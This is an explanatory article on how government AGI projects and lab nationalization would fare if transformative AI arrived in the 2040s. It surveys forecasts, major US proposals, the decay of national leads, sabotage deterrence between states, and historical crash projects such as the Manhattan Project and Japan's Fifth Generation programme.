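# Government AGI projects and nationalization if transformative AI arrives in the 2040s

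## What a government AGI project is, and what a 2040s arrival changes

A government AGI project is a programme in which a state builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) or takes charge of the companies building it. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb in about three years. Most proposals for an AGI version come from the United States and assume that the decisive systems are only a few years away. If those systems arrive in the 2040s instead, the project has to outlast far more changes of president, Congress and budget than the Manhattan Project did. The 2040s date is an assumption, and many informed people expect AGI well before 2040.

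### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary in how capable a system must be. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) counts systems "matching or exceeding humans at most economically useful cognitive work", and notes that some researchers reject the term and prefer "transformative AI". Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Because this term depends on a system's effects rather than its capabilities, a system could qualify as AGI years before it counts as transformative. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* uses "diffusion gap" for the time between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them, and gives even odds that the gap lasts less than ten years. On that estimate, a system built in the mid-2030s might not transform the economy until the 2040s.

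A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A national project is a programme to build AGI that a government starts, funds and directs, whether or not it employs the staff. A crash project is a national project that spends heavily for a few years to reach one defined goal as fast as possible. Nationalization is the transfer of a company or its key assets to state ownership. A government can run a national project without nationalizing a company, if the scientists work for private contractors, and it can nationalize a lab without starting a national project, if the lab just keeps selling chatbots.

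*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which a "US National Project" is a race by the US government to develop advanced AI and then establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and they judge such a project unacceptably dangerous. A government could run a national project without seeking control over other countries' AI development.

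### From reporting duties to full ownership

Soft nationalization falls between leaving the labs alone and taking them over. The state gains increasing control over privately owned labs through contracts, reporting duties, security rules, equity stakes or release decisions. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization usually begins with measures such as subsidies, procurement, export controls and the allocation of computing power rather than with a seizure, and that by this definition it has already begun. This definition is broad enough to include subsidizing a data centre, which does not by itself let a ministry choose which models a company trains there, so it helps to order the forms of control by how many of the lab's decisions the state takes over.

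| Form of control | What the government gains | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Knowledge of what the lab trains and how well it works | Nearly everything |
| Testing before release | An early look at each model | Whether to release it, if the scheme is voluntary |
| Security and export rules | A say over who may handle or buy the technology | What to build |
| Contracts, subsidies, allocation of computing power | Influence, because the lab comes to depend on the support | What to build, if it can afford to refuse |
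| Release veto | Power to keep a model off the market | What to train |
| Compulsory orders | First claim on the lab's output | What to do with the remaining capacity |
| Equity with votes or board seats | A voice in strategy, growing with the stake | Whatever the other owners can outvote |
| Full ownership | All of it | Nothing |

Compulsory orders have a legal basis in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president give defence needs priority in private production. Equity fits the ranking least well, because a small non-voting stake, such as the 5 per cent that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government, transfers income but very little control. A veto over releases gives the government more control, even if it owns no shares.

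In late 2026 the United States was near the light end of government involvement. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), President Trump chose a voluntary partnership, in which developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, over an industry-wide mandate.

### When forecasters expect AGI

The main forecasts date different events, so a year means little unless the event is named. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), polled a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong record at predicting events. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) covers people who had published at leading AI venues. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the survey's forecast dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Metaculus,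 a public forecasting site, pools the estimates of about 1,900 people on its main AGI question. The earliest dates come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the small research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Forecaster | Event | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
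| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition | |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | November 2030 | Middle half of estimates: March 2028 to October 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 | |

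A more demanding definition does not always get a later forecast. Machines that beat people at every task would easily meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, yet AI Impacts' respondents gave a date eight years earlier than the Institute's. The wording of the question matters at least as much as how demanding the definition is. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, respondents gave even odds of it happening by 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers do not know why the answers to the two questions are so far apart.

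The forecasts also depend on who answers. AI Impacts received replies in December 2024 from only a tenth of the researchers it invited, and frontier lab staff were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists a bias in the other direction, which is that surveys of this kind may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. The careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually keen on AI. It also considers the site's definition of AGI too strict in some ways and too loose in others. The tests, as copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, require a single unified system, and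 the robotics test may delay recognition of a system that could already do remote office work. But a system could pass every test and still be unable to work alone for long stretches or produce a new scientific idea.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their estimate of 2050 applies only if that happens. A rough combination of the medians gives a 20 per cent chance by 2039, which reaches 50 per cent sometime between 2050 and 2065. The definition also requires the system to be commercially available, so an equally able system that a government built and kept classified would not count.

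Many informed people expect AGI sooner than these dates. Negele and colleagues find 2030 to 2040 a plausible window, with an earlier date possible. *My AI Opinions* gives even odds by 2034. In a small Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), two thirds thought that AGI already exists or will within five years. Forecasts have also been getting earlier. The even-odds year in AI Impacts' surveys was 2061 in 2016, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that every forecaster it tracks who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer, though only one of them had done so in 2025. In a later update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly closer again.

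The 2040s are still a mainstream forecast. The central estimates of AI Impacts' researchers and of the superforecasters both fall in that decade, and *My AI Opinions*, which leans early, still gives a one-in-four chance of arrival after 2045.

### Slow technology and deliberate delay

AGI could come in the 2040s because the technology proves slow, or because governments hold it back.

If the technology develops slowly, a project founded in the late 2020s will be waiting for capabilities that nobody has. Just over half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19 per cent were confident that current methods suffice. Many in the same poll thought AGI was close, though, so some must have expected the breakthrough soon. Astral Codex Ten lists possible obstacles. Progress may get harder near the top of the human range, where there is less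 material to train on. Models may lack a proper way to keep learning and remembering, or a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 may slow research more than people expect. The AI Impacts dates apply specifically to this slow-technology route. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted them, and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which excludes a political decision to stop.

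If transformative AI arrives in the 2040s because governments deliberately delayed it, the capabilities already exist or are within reach, and governments guard them. The fullest description of this case is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" and offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, would have come in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can inspect. Existing companies still train the models, but under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level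 of the top human experts and use those systems to work on making stronger ones safe. So AGI, on most definitions, still arrives in the 2030s, and only superintelligence is delayed. A full halt could last longer, as Barnett and Scher think the research needed before development could safely resume might take decades.

Sponsors tire of waiting for slow technology. Every new Congress has to renew funding for a result that scientists promised to an earlier one, without a product to look at, and managers come under pressure to announce milestones or quietly lower the goal. A lapse in funding is expensive because staff leave and chips age, but it is seldom dangerous because there is not yet a capability for a rival to steal.

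Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons why restraint on AI development weakens with time. The first is that agreements don't last. The START and New START treaties on nuclear arms together held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The second is that hidden hardware keeps working. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a dangerous result. The third is that training gets cheaper, until a system that once took a city-sized data centre fits on university hardware and inspection stops working. A plan that relies on restraint therefore has to finish within a decade or two. A year of neglect could permanently undo a project that enforces restraint, while it would only set back one that is waiting to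 build AGI. A president can also leave an agreement without asking for a budget, as one did with the Iran deal in 2018.

A plan for one route therefore does not carry over to the other. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that if AI is merely on course for some impressive innovations in the 2040s, its author is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. A project may also move from waiting to guarding if slow progress eventually produces a system that governments decide to hold back. Its staff would then have to do work they were not hired for.

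### The calendar

Most forecasters who imagine a national AGI project think it would be short. The median Metaculus forecast for the launch of an AGI project modelled on Manhattan or Apollo is February 2028, less than three years before the site's date for the first general AI system. Metaculus users give an 11 per cent chance that the group behind the first AGI will belong to a government project. Fewer than a hundred people answered each question.

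Suppose that a US project starts in January 2027. The table compares success by January 2030 with success in January 2045.

| What the project lives through | Success by January 2030 | Success in January 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential elections | 1 (2028) | 5 (2028 to 2044) |
| Congressional elections | 1 (2028) | 9 (2028 to 2044) |
| Annual appropriations | 3 (fiscal years 2028 to 2030) | 18 (fiscal years 2028 to 2045) |

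The count of budgets starts with 2028 because a project launched in January 2027 initially uses money that Congress has already approved for fiscal year 2027. The US fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends. Congress funds a programme in two steps. An authorization permits the programme, and an appropriation provides the money. One authorization can cover several years, but Congress usually has to pass a new appropriation each year.

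The Constitution bars anyone from winning the presidency more than twice, so at least three people hold the office during the eighteen years. Every Senate seat comes up for election three times. The project may also succeed at an awkward time, since the winner of the November 2044 election takes office on 20 January 2045.

If each annual budget leaves the project intact with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it survives *n* budgets intact is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 95 per cent, that is 86 per cent for three budgets and 40 per cent for eighteen. Real votes are not independent, because a programme with jobs in many congressional districts becomes harder to cut, while one that has disappointed its committee may keep doing so. A single cut also need not end the project. Still, an annual risk that is minor for a three-year project becomes the main threat to an eighteen-year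 one.

Over that longer span a project can fail at any of these points:

- Its founders start before anyone knows which obstacles stand in the way, and spend the money on methods that lead nowhere.
- Congress cuts or freezes the budget, and the staff whom the project most needs go elsewhere.
- A new administration undoes its predecessor's bargain with the labs over who owns and controls them.
- The state draws researchers and chips away from private labs and makes worse use of them.
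- Classification, the legal restriction of information to cleared people who need it, separates the researchers for decades from outsiders who could catch their mistakes.
- Contractors or the politicians in power bend the agency to their own ends before it has built anything.
- Where governments are holding back a capability within reach, one of them leaves the agreement or a hidden programme overtakes it.

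## What the main proposals assume about time

Three of the five best-known proposals for a US project depend on events in the 2020s, and the other two give no date. If AGI doesn't arrive until the 2040s, their arguments for a national project will have to hold for far longer than intended.

### The proposals

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the most influential version in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence by 2030. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thinks this need not mean outright nationalization, and might resemble the Defense Department's relationship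 with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He argues that start-ups cannot keep Chinese intelligence out, that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that competition would push some labs to neglect safety.

He presents this mainly as a forecast. He expects the project to start once leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close and a frightening demonstration convinces Washington that the technology will decide wars. His examples are an AI system that helps novices make bioweapons and one that hacks critical systems on its own. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs could have the same effect. He expects the government to be late, as it was with the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

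The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, formally recommended the idea in November 2024. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's ten key recommendations is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the industry's supplies a DX rating, the highest priority under the rules that put defence orders ahead of others.

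The Commission does not specify a date, a budget or a condition for stopping. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since it requires systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. AI Impacts' researchers placed a similar event in 2042, so on their estimate the race the Commission recommended would last about eighteen years.

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, recommends running several "moonshot" programmes in parallel. The think tank reasons that AGI depends less purely on hardware than the space race did, so the government can pursue more than one attempt. A general would lead the construction of a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID vaccine programme. A steering committee would sit for six months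 to launch the programmes, and a national infrastructure bank would lend to longer-term projects. The memo divides AGI into levels and predicts that the next level will arrive in 2025. It leaves the question of nationalization for the government to clarify.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) focuses on security. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, from lab researchers to former special forces operators, and concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They think a national project would need a new data centre with security designed in from the start, and that it should disrupt similar projects abroad. In April 2025 many people in Silicon Valley believed that AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away. If that was right, Harris and Harris write,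 the government might have to break ground on a secure gigawatt-scale site within months. They do not claim that superintelligence will certainly come soon, but they argue that the infrastructure takes years to build, so a government that waits for proof will build it too late.

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), a Lawfare article, proposes the Apollo programme as a better model than the Manhattan Project. Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimate that Manhattan and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion a year today. Their programme would be public and civilian. It would help small businesses adopt AI, pay for uses in education and health care, expand nuclear power, fund safety research and support technical approaches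 that companies neglect. They fear that a secret military project would erode public trust in AI, as the association with weapons did for nuclear power. They give no date for AGI, and most of what they propose would be useful without it.

### If AGI is not near

Aschenbrenner limits his argument to a fast arrival. He writes that regulation "may be appropriate in worlds in which AI develops more slowly", but he prefers a government project because he expects one chaotic year in which officials must make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. Within two months, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the claim that AGI is imminent rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

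The chaotic year could still come after an eighteen-year wait. However, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons to expect a slower finish. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip production, and the faster of these processes will probably be automated earlier. A late explosion in capability is therefore more likely to depend on building chips, which takes time. Second, if each improvement is difficult and expensive, AGI arrives later and progress after it is slower too. A slower finish would give governments more warning, and they might have human-level AI systems to help them respond.

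Both reasons apply only if the technology is slow to develop. If governments have agreed to hold back a capability within reach, the end of that agreement could set off the scramble that Aschenbrenner describes. His argument would then support having a plan for an emergency takeover at short notice, but it would not by itself justify running a project for eighteen years.

A long wait also makes some practical problems easier. Harris and Harris warn that replacing Chinese components in American data centres will take years that the country may not have, but a 2040s arrival would provide that time. A secure site begun in 2025, however, would go through several generations of chips before transformative AI arrived, so the case for starting early is stronger for the supply chain than for the site.

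The DX rating has the opposite problem. It suits a short emergency, because giving one industry priority makes other customers wait. Over eighteen years, other defence programmes would stay behind AI in the queue for the same parts and materials, and their supporters in Congress would presumably object.

### How long a national lead lasts

The proposals disagree about whether the United States has a lead to protect. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months could decide a war. Harris and Harris write that until the government secures the labs, "there is no lead for us to lose", because China can copy whatever they produce. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. If he was right and the labs did not improve their security in time, a project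 starting in 2027 would be too late to protect those breakthroughs but could still protect later ones.

Even if the US lead is real today, it rests largely on things that change quickly. In the Special Competitive Studies Project's comparison, the United States has better models, an edge in chips and almost nine times as much private investment in AI as China had in 2023. China generates about twice as much electricity, and its government has pledged at least double the US federal support for semiconductors. Power stations and chip factories take years to build but last for decades, so they matter more in a longer race than models, which are out of date within a year or two, or investors, who can leave at any time. Chessen and Martell add that China plans 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is expanding its annual power generation five times as fast as the United States.

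Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American labs will very likely achieve it. By 2035 the United States is still the probable leader, but China has a substantial chance, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead. China might even have an advantage, because late progress would depend more on chip production and China may be better at expanding industry quickly. These odds are the judgements of a few researchers, who did not use a model and call their note rough. They expect the shift partly because American export controls matter less once China has a complete chip industry of its own.

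A project meant to protect a head start achieves little if it finishes after the lead has gone, and a longer race gives followers more time to catch up. Suppose the leader starts 12 months ahead and the follower closes a fixed share *r* of the remaining gap each year. After *n* years the lead is 12(1 − *r*)ⁿ months. If *r* is 10 per cent, the lead is still 8.7 months after three years, but only 1.8 months after eighteen. These numbers are invented, and a leader can also pull ahead again.

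Countries sometimes lead in technology for decades. The Special Competitive Studies Project points out that the United States led in machinery, electrification and digital technology. Chessen and Martell follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in arguing that a country's technological power depends more on how widely it uses a technology than on who invents it. If they are right, a government that expects AGI in the 2040s would strengthen its position more by spreading AI through the economy than by restricting access to its best models.

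### Whether an emergency can hold support together

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast of public support on the US response to COVID in the spring of 2020. Within a few weeks the country went from ignoring the virus to shutting down, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. This is good evidence that Congress can act fast when it is frightened. To fund an AGI project until 2045, Congress would have to stay frightened through eighteen budgets or find another reason to keep funding it.

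If a project's founders win funding by predicting superintelligence for 2030 and it does not arrive, their successors will have to explain the mistake while asking for more money. Fewer people will believe the next warning, even if it is correct.

Rivalry between states can last much longer than an emergency. The Cold War supported large American military and space programmes for decades, in calm years and crises. Competition with China, which the Commission, the Special Competitive Studies Project and Harris and Harris all cite, could do the same for an AGI project. The project would then depend on relations with China staying bad. A lasting settlement with Beijing would remove the main reason for it, and a project that served only as a weapon in that rivalry would have few other supporters. Apollo-style spending on energy, education and health care would at least have its own beneficiaries.

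### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change if all Western AGI development happened in one project. A merger would end competition between Western labs and remove some of the pressure to neglect safety. They suspect this gain would be smaller than it looks, because teams within the project could still race each other, and governments could use regulation to slow several separate projects. Competition also does some good, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

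The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A project with all the West's chips would move faster, and a larger lead would let the United States slow down at the dangerous stage between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently. Bureaucracy and the loss of independent teams could slow the American project, and China could try to delay it further, for example by blockading Taiwan. Pausing the project might also be politically difficult if politicians had sold it as a race.

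Hadshar and Davidson think that merging AI projects would make model weights, the files that contain a trained model, harder to steal but more worth stealing, and they cannot tell which effect is stronger. A single project has fewer separate systems to defend and can use the government's best protection, but attacks might come earlier and with more force. If it grew much larger than the separate projects combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Several companies could reach a high standard of security too if the government helped or compelled them. Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very unsure.

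Several of their arguments change if the race lasts eighteen years.

| Argument | Race of a few years | Race of eighteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled chips speed up a single project | Strong, because rivals have little time to respond | Weak, because today's chips wear out and new production decides who has most |
| China merges its labs in response | May come too late to matter | China has ample time |
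| A bigger lead makes room for a pause | Useful if the lead survives until the dangerous stage | Only the lead that remains at the end is any use |
| Bureaucracy and fewer independent teams slow research | A modest cost | A cost that builds up, above all if the project has picked the wrong method |
| A single project gets better security | Valuable, because separate companies cannot catch up in time | Less valuable, because companies can adopt the same methods as they get cheaper |
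| Early attacks find the project unprepared | A serious danger | Less serious, because the project has time to build its defences |

A long wait for AGI weakens the case for merging projects more than the case against it, because a merger adds speed mostly at the start while the loss of variety grows every year. A government that expects AGI in the 2040s could put off the decision, keep several projects going and prepare a legal route to merge them if a short race began. It would give up some security in the meantime, which matters most if the labs already have something dangerous.

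### Sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would intervene if one country tried to dominate the world through AI. A state that expects to lose such a race has a strong reason to stop the winner before it finishes, and AI projects are fairly easy to damage, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this view, a Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke attacks that prevent it from succeeding.

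Harris and Harris describe a similar danger, which they heard about from national security professionals. China might watch an American lab get close to superintelligence, steal what it needs, quietly sabotage the lab and let Chinese companies finish the work. Harris and Harris propose that the United States make disrupting rival projects part of its national project from the beginning. The Special Competitive Studies Project likewise asks for the president to have options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries turn into weapons.

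A project that lasts two decades gives its enemies more time to recruit insiders, tamper with suppliers and map the sites. But each act of sabotage does less harm. A six-month delay could decide a three-year race, but a project with fifteen years left can recover from it. A rival also has little reason to risk a war for most of that time, because the project has not yet produced anything decisive and the rival can respond more safely by building its own.

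The danger of open attack would be greatest when one country was close to building AGI, or when its rival wrongly believed it was. The risk of that mistake grows with time, because an American agency that has to impress Congress every year will tend to announce progress, and officials in Beijing will read the same announcements. Secrecy would leave them guessing, which may be no safer. Two decades would give both countries time to negotiate inspections and limits that they could not arrange during a three-year race, provided that neither has already committed itself to disrupting the other's work.

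### How likely a US government project is

Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important technologies invented between 1880 and 2023. In a slightly revised version of the list, the US government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 cases (28 per cent), where control means making at least half of the important decisions about development and use. The counts are fractional because some technologies had several developers. The government's share was 35 per cent during the world wars and the Cold War, and 19 per cent in other years. It was 38 per cent for expensive technologies and 24 per cent for the rest. The share did not clearly decline over time.

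This evidence is thin. Only eight of the cases were expensive, and the government controlled three of them. The list omits major technologies such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR and does not date inventions by a consistent standard. Still, the pattern suggests that the odds in the 2040s depend heavily on whether the United States is then in something like a cold war.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a forecasting workshop on the same subject. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. The experts had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and major AI companies. Each participant gave a private estimate, saw the others' estimates and reasons, looked at historical data, joined a discussion and then gave a final estimate. The organizers averaged the results.

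The forecast concerns an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Participants assumed that someone in the United States builds the first such system by the end of 2035, and estimated the probability that it comes from a government-led project. In such a project, the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. A system that a company builds alone does not count, even if the company later gives the government a copy.

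The average answer was 34 per cent. Forecasters averaged 28 per cent and policy experts 40 per cent. Participants also gave a range that they were 90 per cent confident would contain an ideally informed forecaster's answer, and the average range ran from 11 to 61 per cent. The 34 per cent is the total for five forms of project.

| Form of project | Probability | Main doubt among participants |
|---|---|---|
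| Government-led consortium of labs | 14% | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One private contractor | 9% | The government will not want to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Government labs are far behind in talent and computing power |
| Company nationalized during development | 4% | Voters and lobbyists would oppose it |
| Company compelled by law | 3% | Public opinion and company lobbying are against it |

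If there is a government-led project, participants gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency controls it.

The historical data would have justified higher estimates. The organizers had sorted 35 American innovations into five groups, and the government led 78 per cent of the very large projects but only 23 per cent of past AI developments. With equal weight on each group, their statistical tool gave 59 per cent. Most participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing the data, and the discussion changed few minds. The group had only eleven people, and there is little evidence about the method's accuracy over periods this long.

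The workshop's 2035 limit excludes the 2040s, and some of the participants' reasons would apply differently at a later date. Four doubted that a slow-moving government could start a project before the system arrived. Having eighteen years to prepare would largely remove that objection. The organizers conclude that only a late arrival would let the government gather enough staff and resources to build the system itself. Three participants thought a project more likely if China seemed close to matching the United States, as Forethought expects by 2045. So the chance that the government leads the successful American project could well be higher than 34 per cent in the 2040s.

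But the workshop also assumed that the United States would build the first such system. If China is equally likely to build it first, and no other country is in contention, an unchanged 34 per cent becomes a 17 per cent chance that a US government project does so. The 34 per cent would have to double to 68 per cent to keep the overall chance at 34 per cent.

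## Whether a crash project can start too early

Extra money and staff speed up an AGI project only if its leaders know which problems to assign them. A government that starts too early can spend years on the wrong problems. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell that AGI was close enough for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build it.

### The runway

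Levin and Maas use "runway" for the stage at which researchers understand the remaining obstacles well enough for money and staff to overcome them. At that stage, a huge national effort could do in a few years what would otherwise take more than ten. They loosely put the length of such an effort at between three and a half years (the Manhattan Project) and eight (Apollo).

Whether a sprint works depends on what Levin and Maas call a problem's surface area, meaning how many people can usefully work on it at once. Hiring a thousand more researchers can help if the problem splits into parts that separate teams can solve side by side, but it does little to speed up a chain of ideas in which each depends on the one before. They give the hypothetical example of a US government that set out in 1932 to find military uses for nuclear physics. Even if it had spent 40 per cent of GDP, it would probably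 still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the money should be spent on.

They thought in 2020 that the runway to AGI was most likely still some way off, but that it might already have begun unnoticed, or might never appear because one inexpensive discovery would suddenly turn existing systems into AGI. They considered a sudden discovery unlikely, since the atomic bomb, the moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all took large-scale engineering. This is weak evidence because the list includes only big projects that succeeded. It leaves out big projects that failed and inventions that needed only an insight.

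Levin and Maas propose six signs that a runway is near. Each can mislead.

| Sign | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have a list of sub-problems that together amount to AGI | Separate teams can work on them | The list may omit the hardest part, or the solutions may not fit together |
| They can estimate how results improve with computing power, data and training time | A government knows what to buy | The results they measure may not be the ones AGI needs |
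| Progress depends more on equipment than on new ideas | Money reliably buys equipment | Labs may buy equipment because ideas are not for sale |
| Each likely obstacle has several possible solutions | One failure does not stop the work | All the solutions may share a mistaken assumption |
| Experiments give quick results | Teams can correct their mistakes | Researchers may drift towards tasks that are easy to score |
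| Labs seek far more money, or governments turn secretive and nationalistic | Insiders may know something | They may be copying or fearing one another |

Levin and Maas concede that the signs are vague, and say that if anyone could make them fully concrete, the distance to the runway would already be clear. They set no thresholds and do not say how many signs are enough. They also expect governments to act before being sure. Officials who believe their own country can sprint to AGI will assume that a rival can too, and may start at once to avoid coming second.

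### What physicists knew before the Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb is the standard example of a crash project that started at the right time.

| Date | Event | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find barium in uranium that they have bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explain why | Uranium nuclei can split |
| Spring 1939 | Teams in Paris and New York measure the neutrons that fission releases | A chain reaction is possible in principle |
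| March 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculate that about a kilogram of pure uranium-235 would make a bomb | An aircraft could carry one, although their figure is far too low |
| Early 1941 | Chemists in California identify plutonium and show that it also splits | There is a second possible material |
| August 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District | |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first self-sustaining chain reaction | Reactors work, so factories could make plutonium |
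| Summer 1944 | Los Alamos abandons its first design for a plutonium bomb | The simple design will not work with plutonium from reactors |
| July 1945 | The first test, in New Mexico | The replacement design works |

By the time the army took over, small teams had answered the main scientific question, whether a bomb was possible, in less than four years and for a tiny fraction of the final cost. According to Situational Awareness, many scientists who had doubted the bomb changed their minds as experimental results came in, and the government committed only after most of them had.

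The open questions in 1942 were how to make the bomb material and how to set it off. Nobody knew which method of separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium would work in a factory, so the project built plants for more than one. It put up a huge plant to separate uranium as a gas while chemists were still looking for a usable barrier to filter the gas through. At Los Alamos, physicists planned a gun design that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors would start the reaction too early for this design to work. They switched to implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, and tested it about a year later. The gun design still worked for uranium, so even a complete failure with plutonium would have left them with a bomb.

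A runway can therefore include serious unsolved problems, provided that the theory is sound and each problem has more than one possible way around it. A runway can also be hard to recognize at the time. In 1942 German officials, who knew of the same discovery, decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and kept their own programme small.

The comparison between the atomic bomb and AGI is weakest on theory. Physicists could measure a speck of uranium and calculate roughly what a large piece would do, and they agreed on what would count as an explosion. AI researchers can predict some effects of a larger training run, but they have no comparable theory of general intelligence and do not agree on what would count as AGI.

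### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project from fiscal 1982 to fiscal 1992. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reproduces an overview by Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project. After three years of study and well over a hundred committee meetings, the planners chose to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge. They wanted a prototype with a thousand processors working in parallel, making 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second.

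*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. MITI planned a ten-year project and added an eleventh year to evaluate and improve the system.

The planners committed early to logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them. Furukawa writes that nobody had done systematic research of this kind with their chosen language, Prolog, before the project began. The team then found that Prolog had no built-in way to run several processes at once, a serious fault in a project about parallel computing. The team therefore had to invent a basic part of its method after the project had started spending. One researcher designed a replacement, which Furukawa calls the project's most important achievement.

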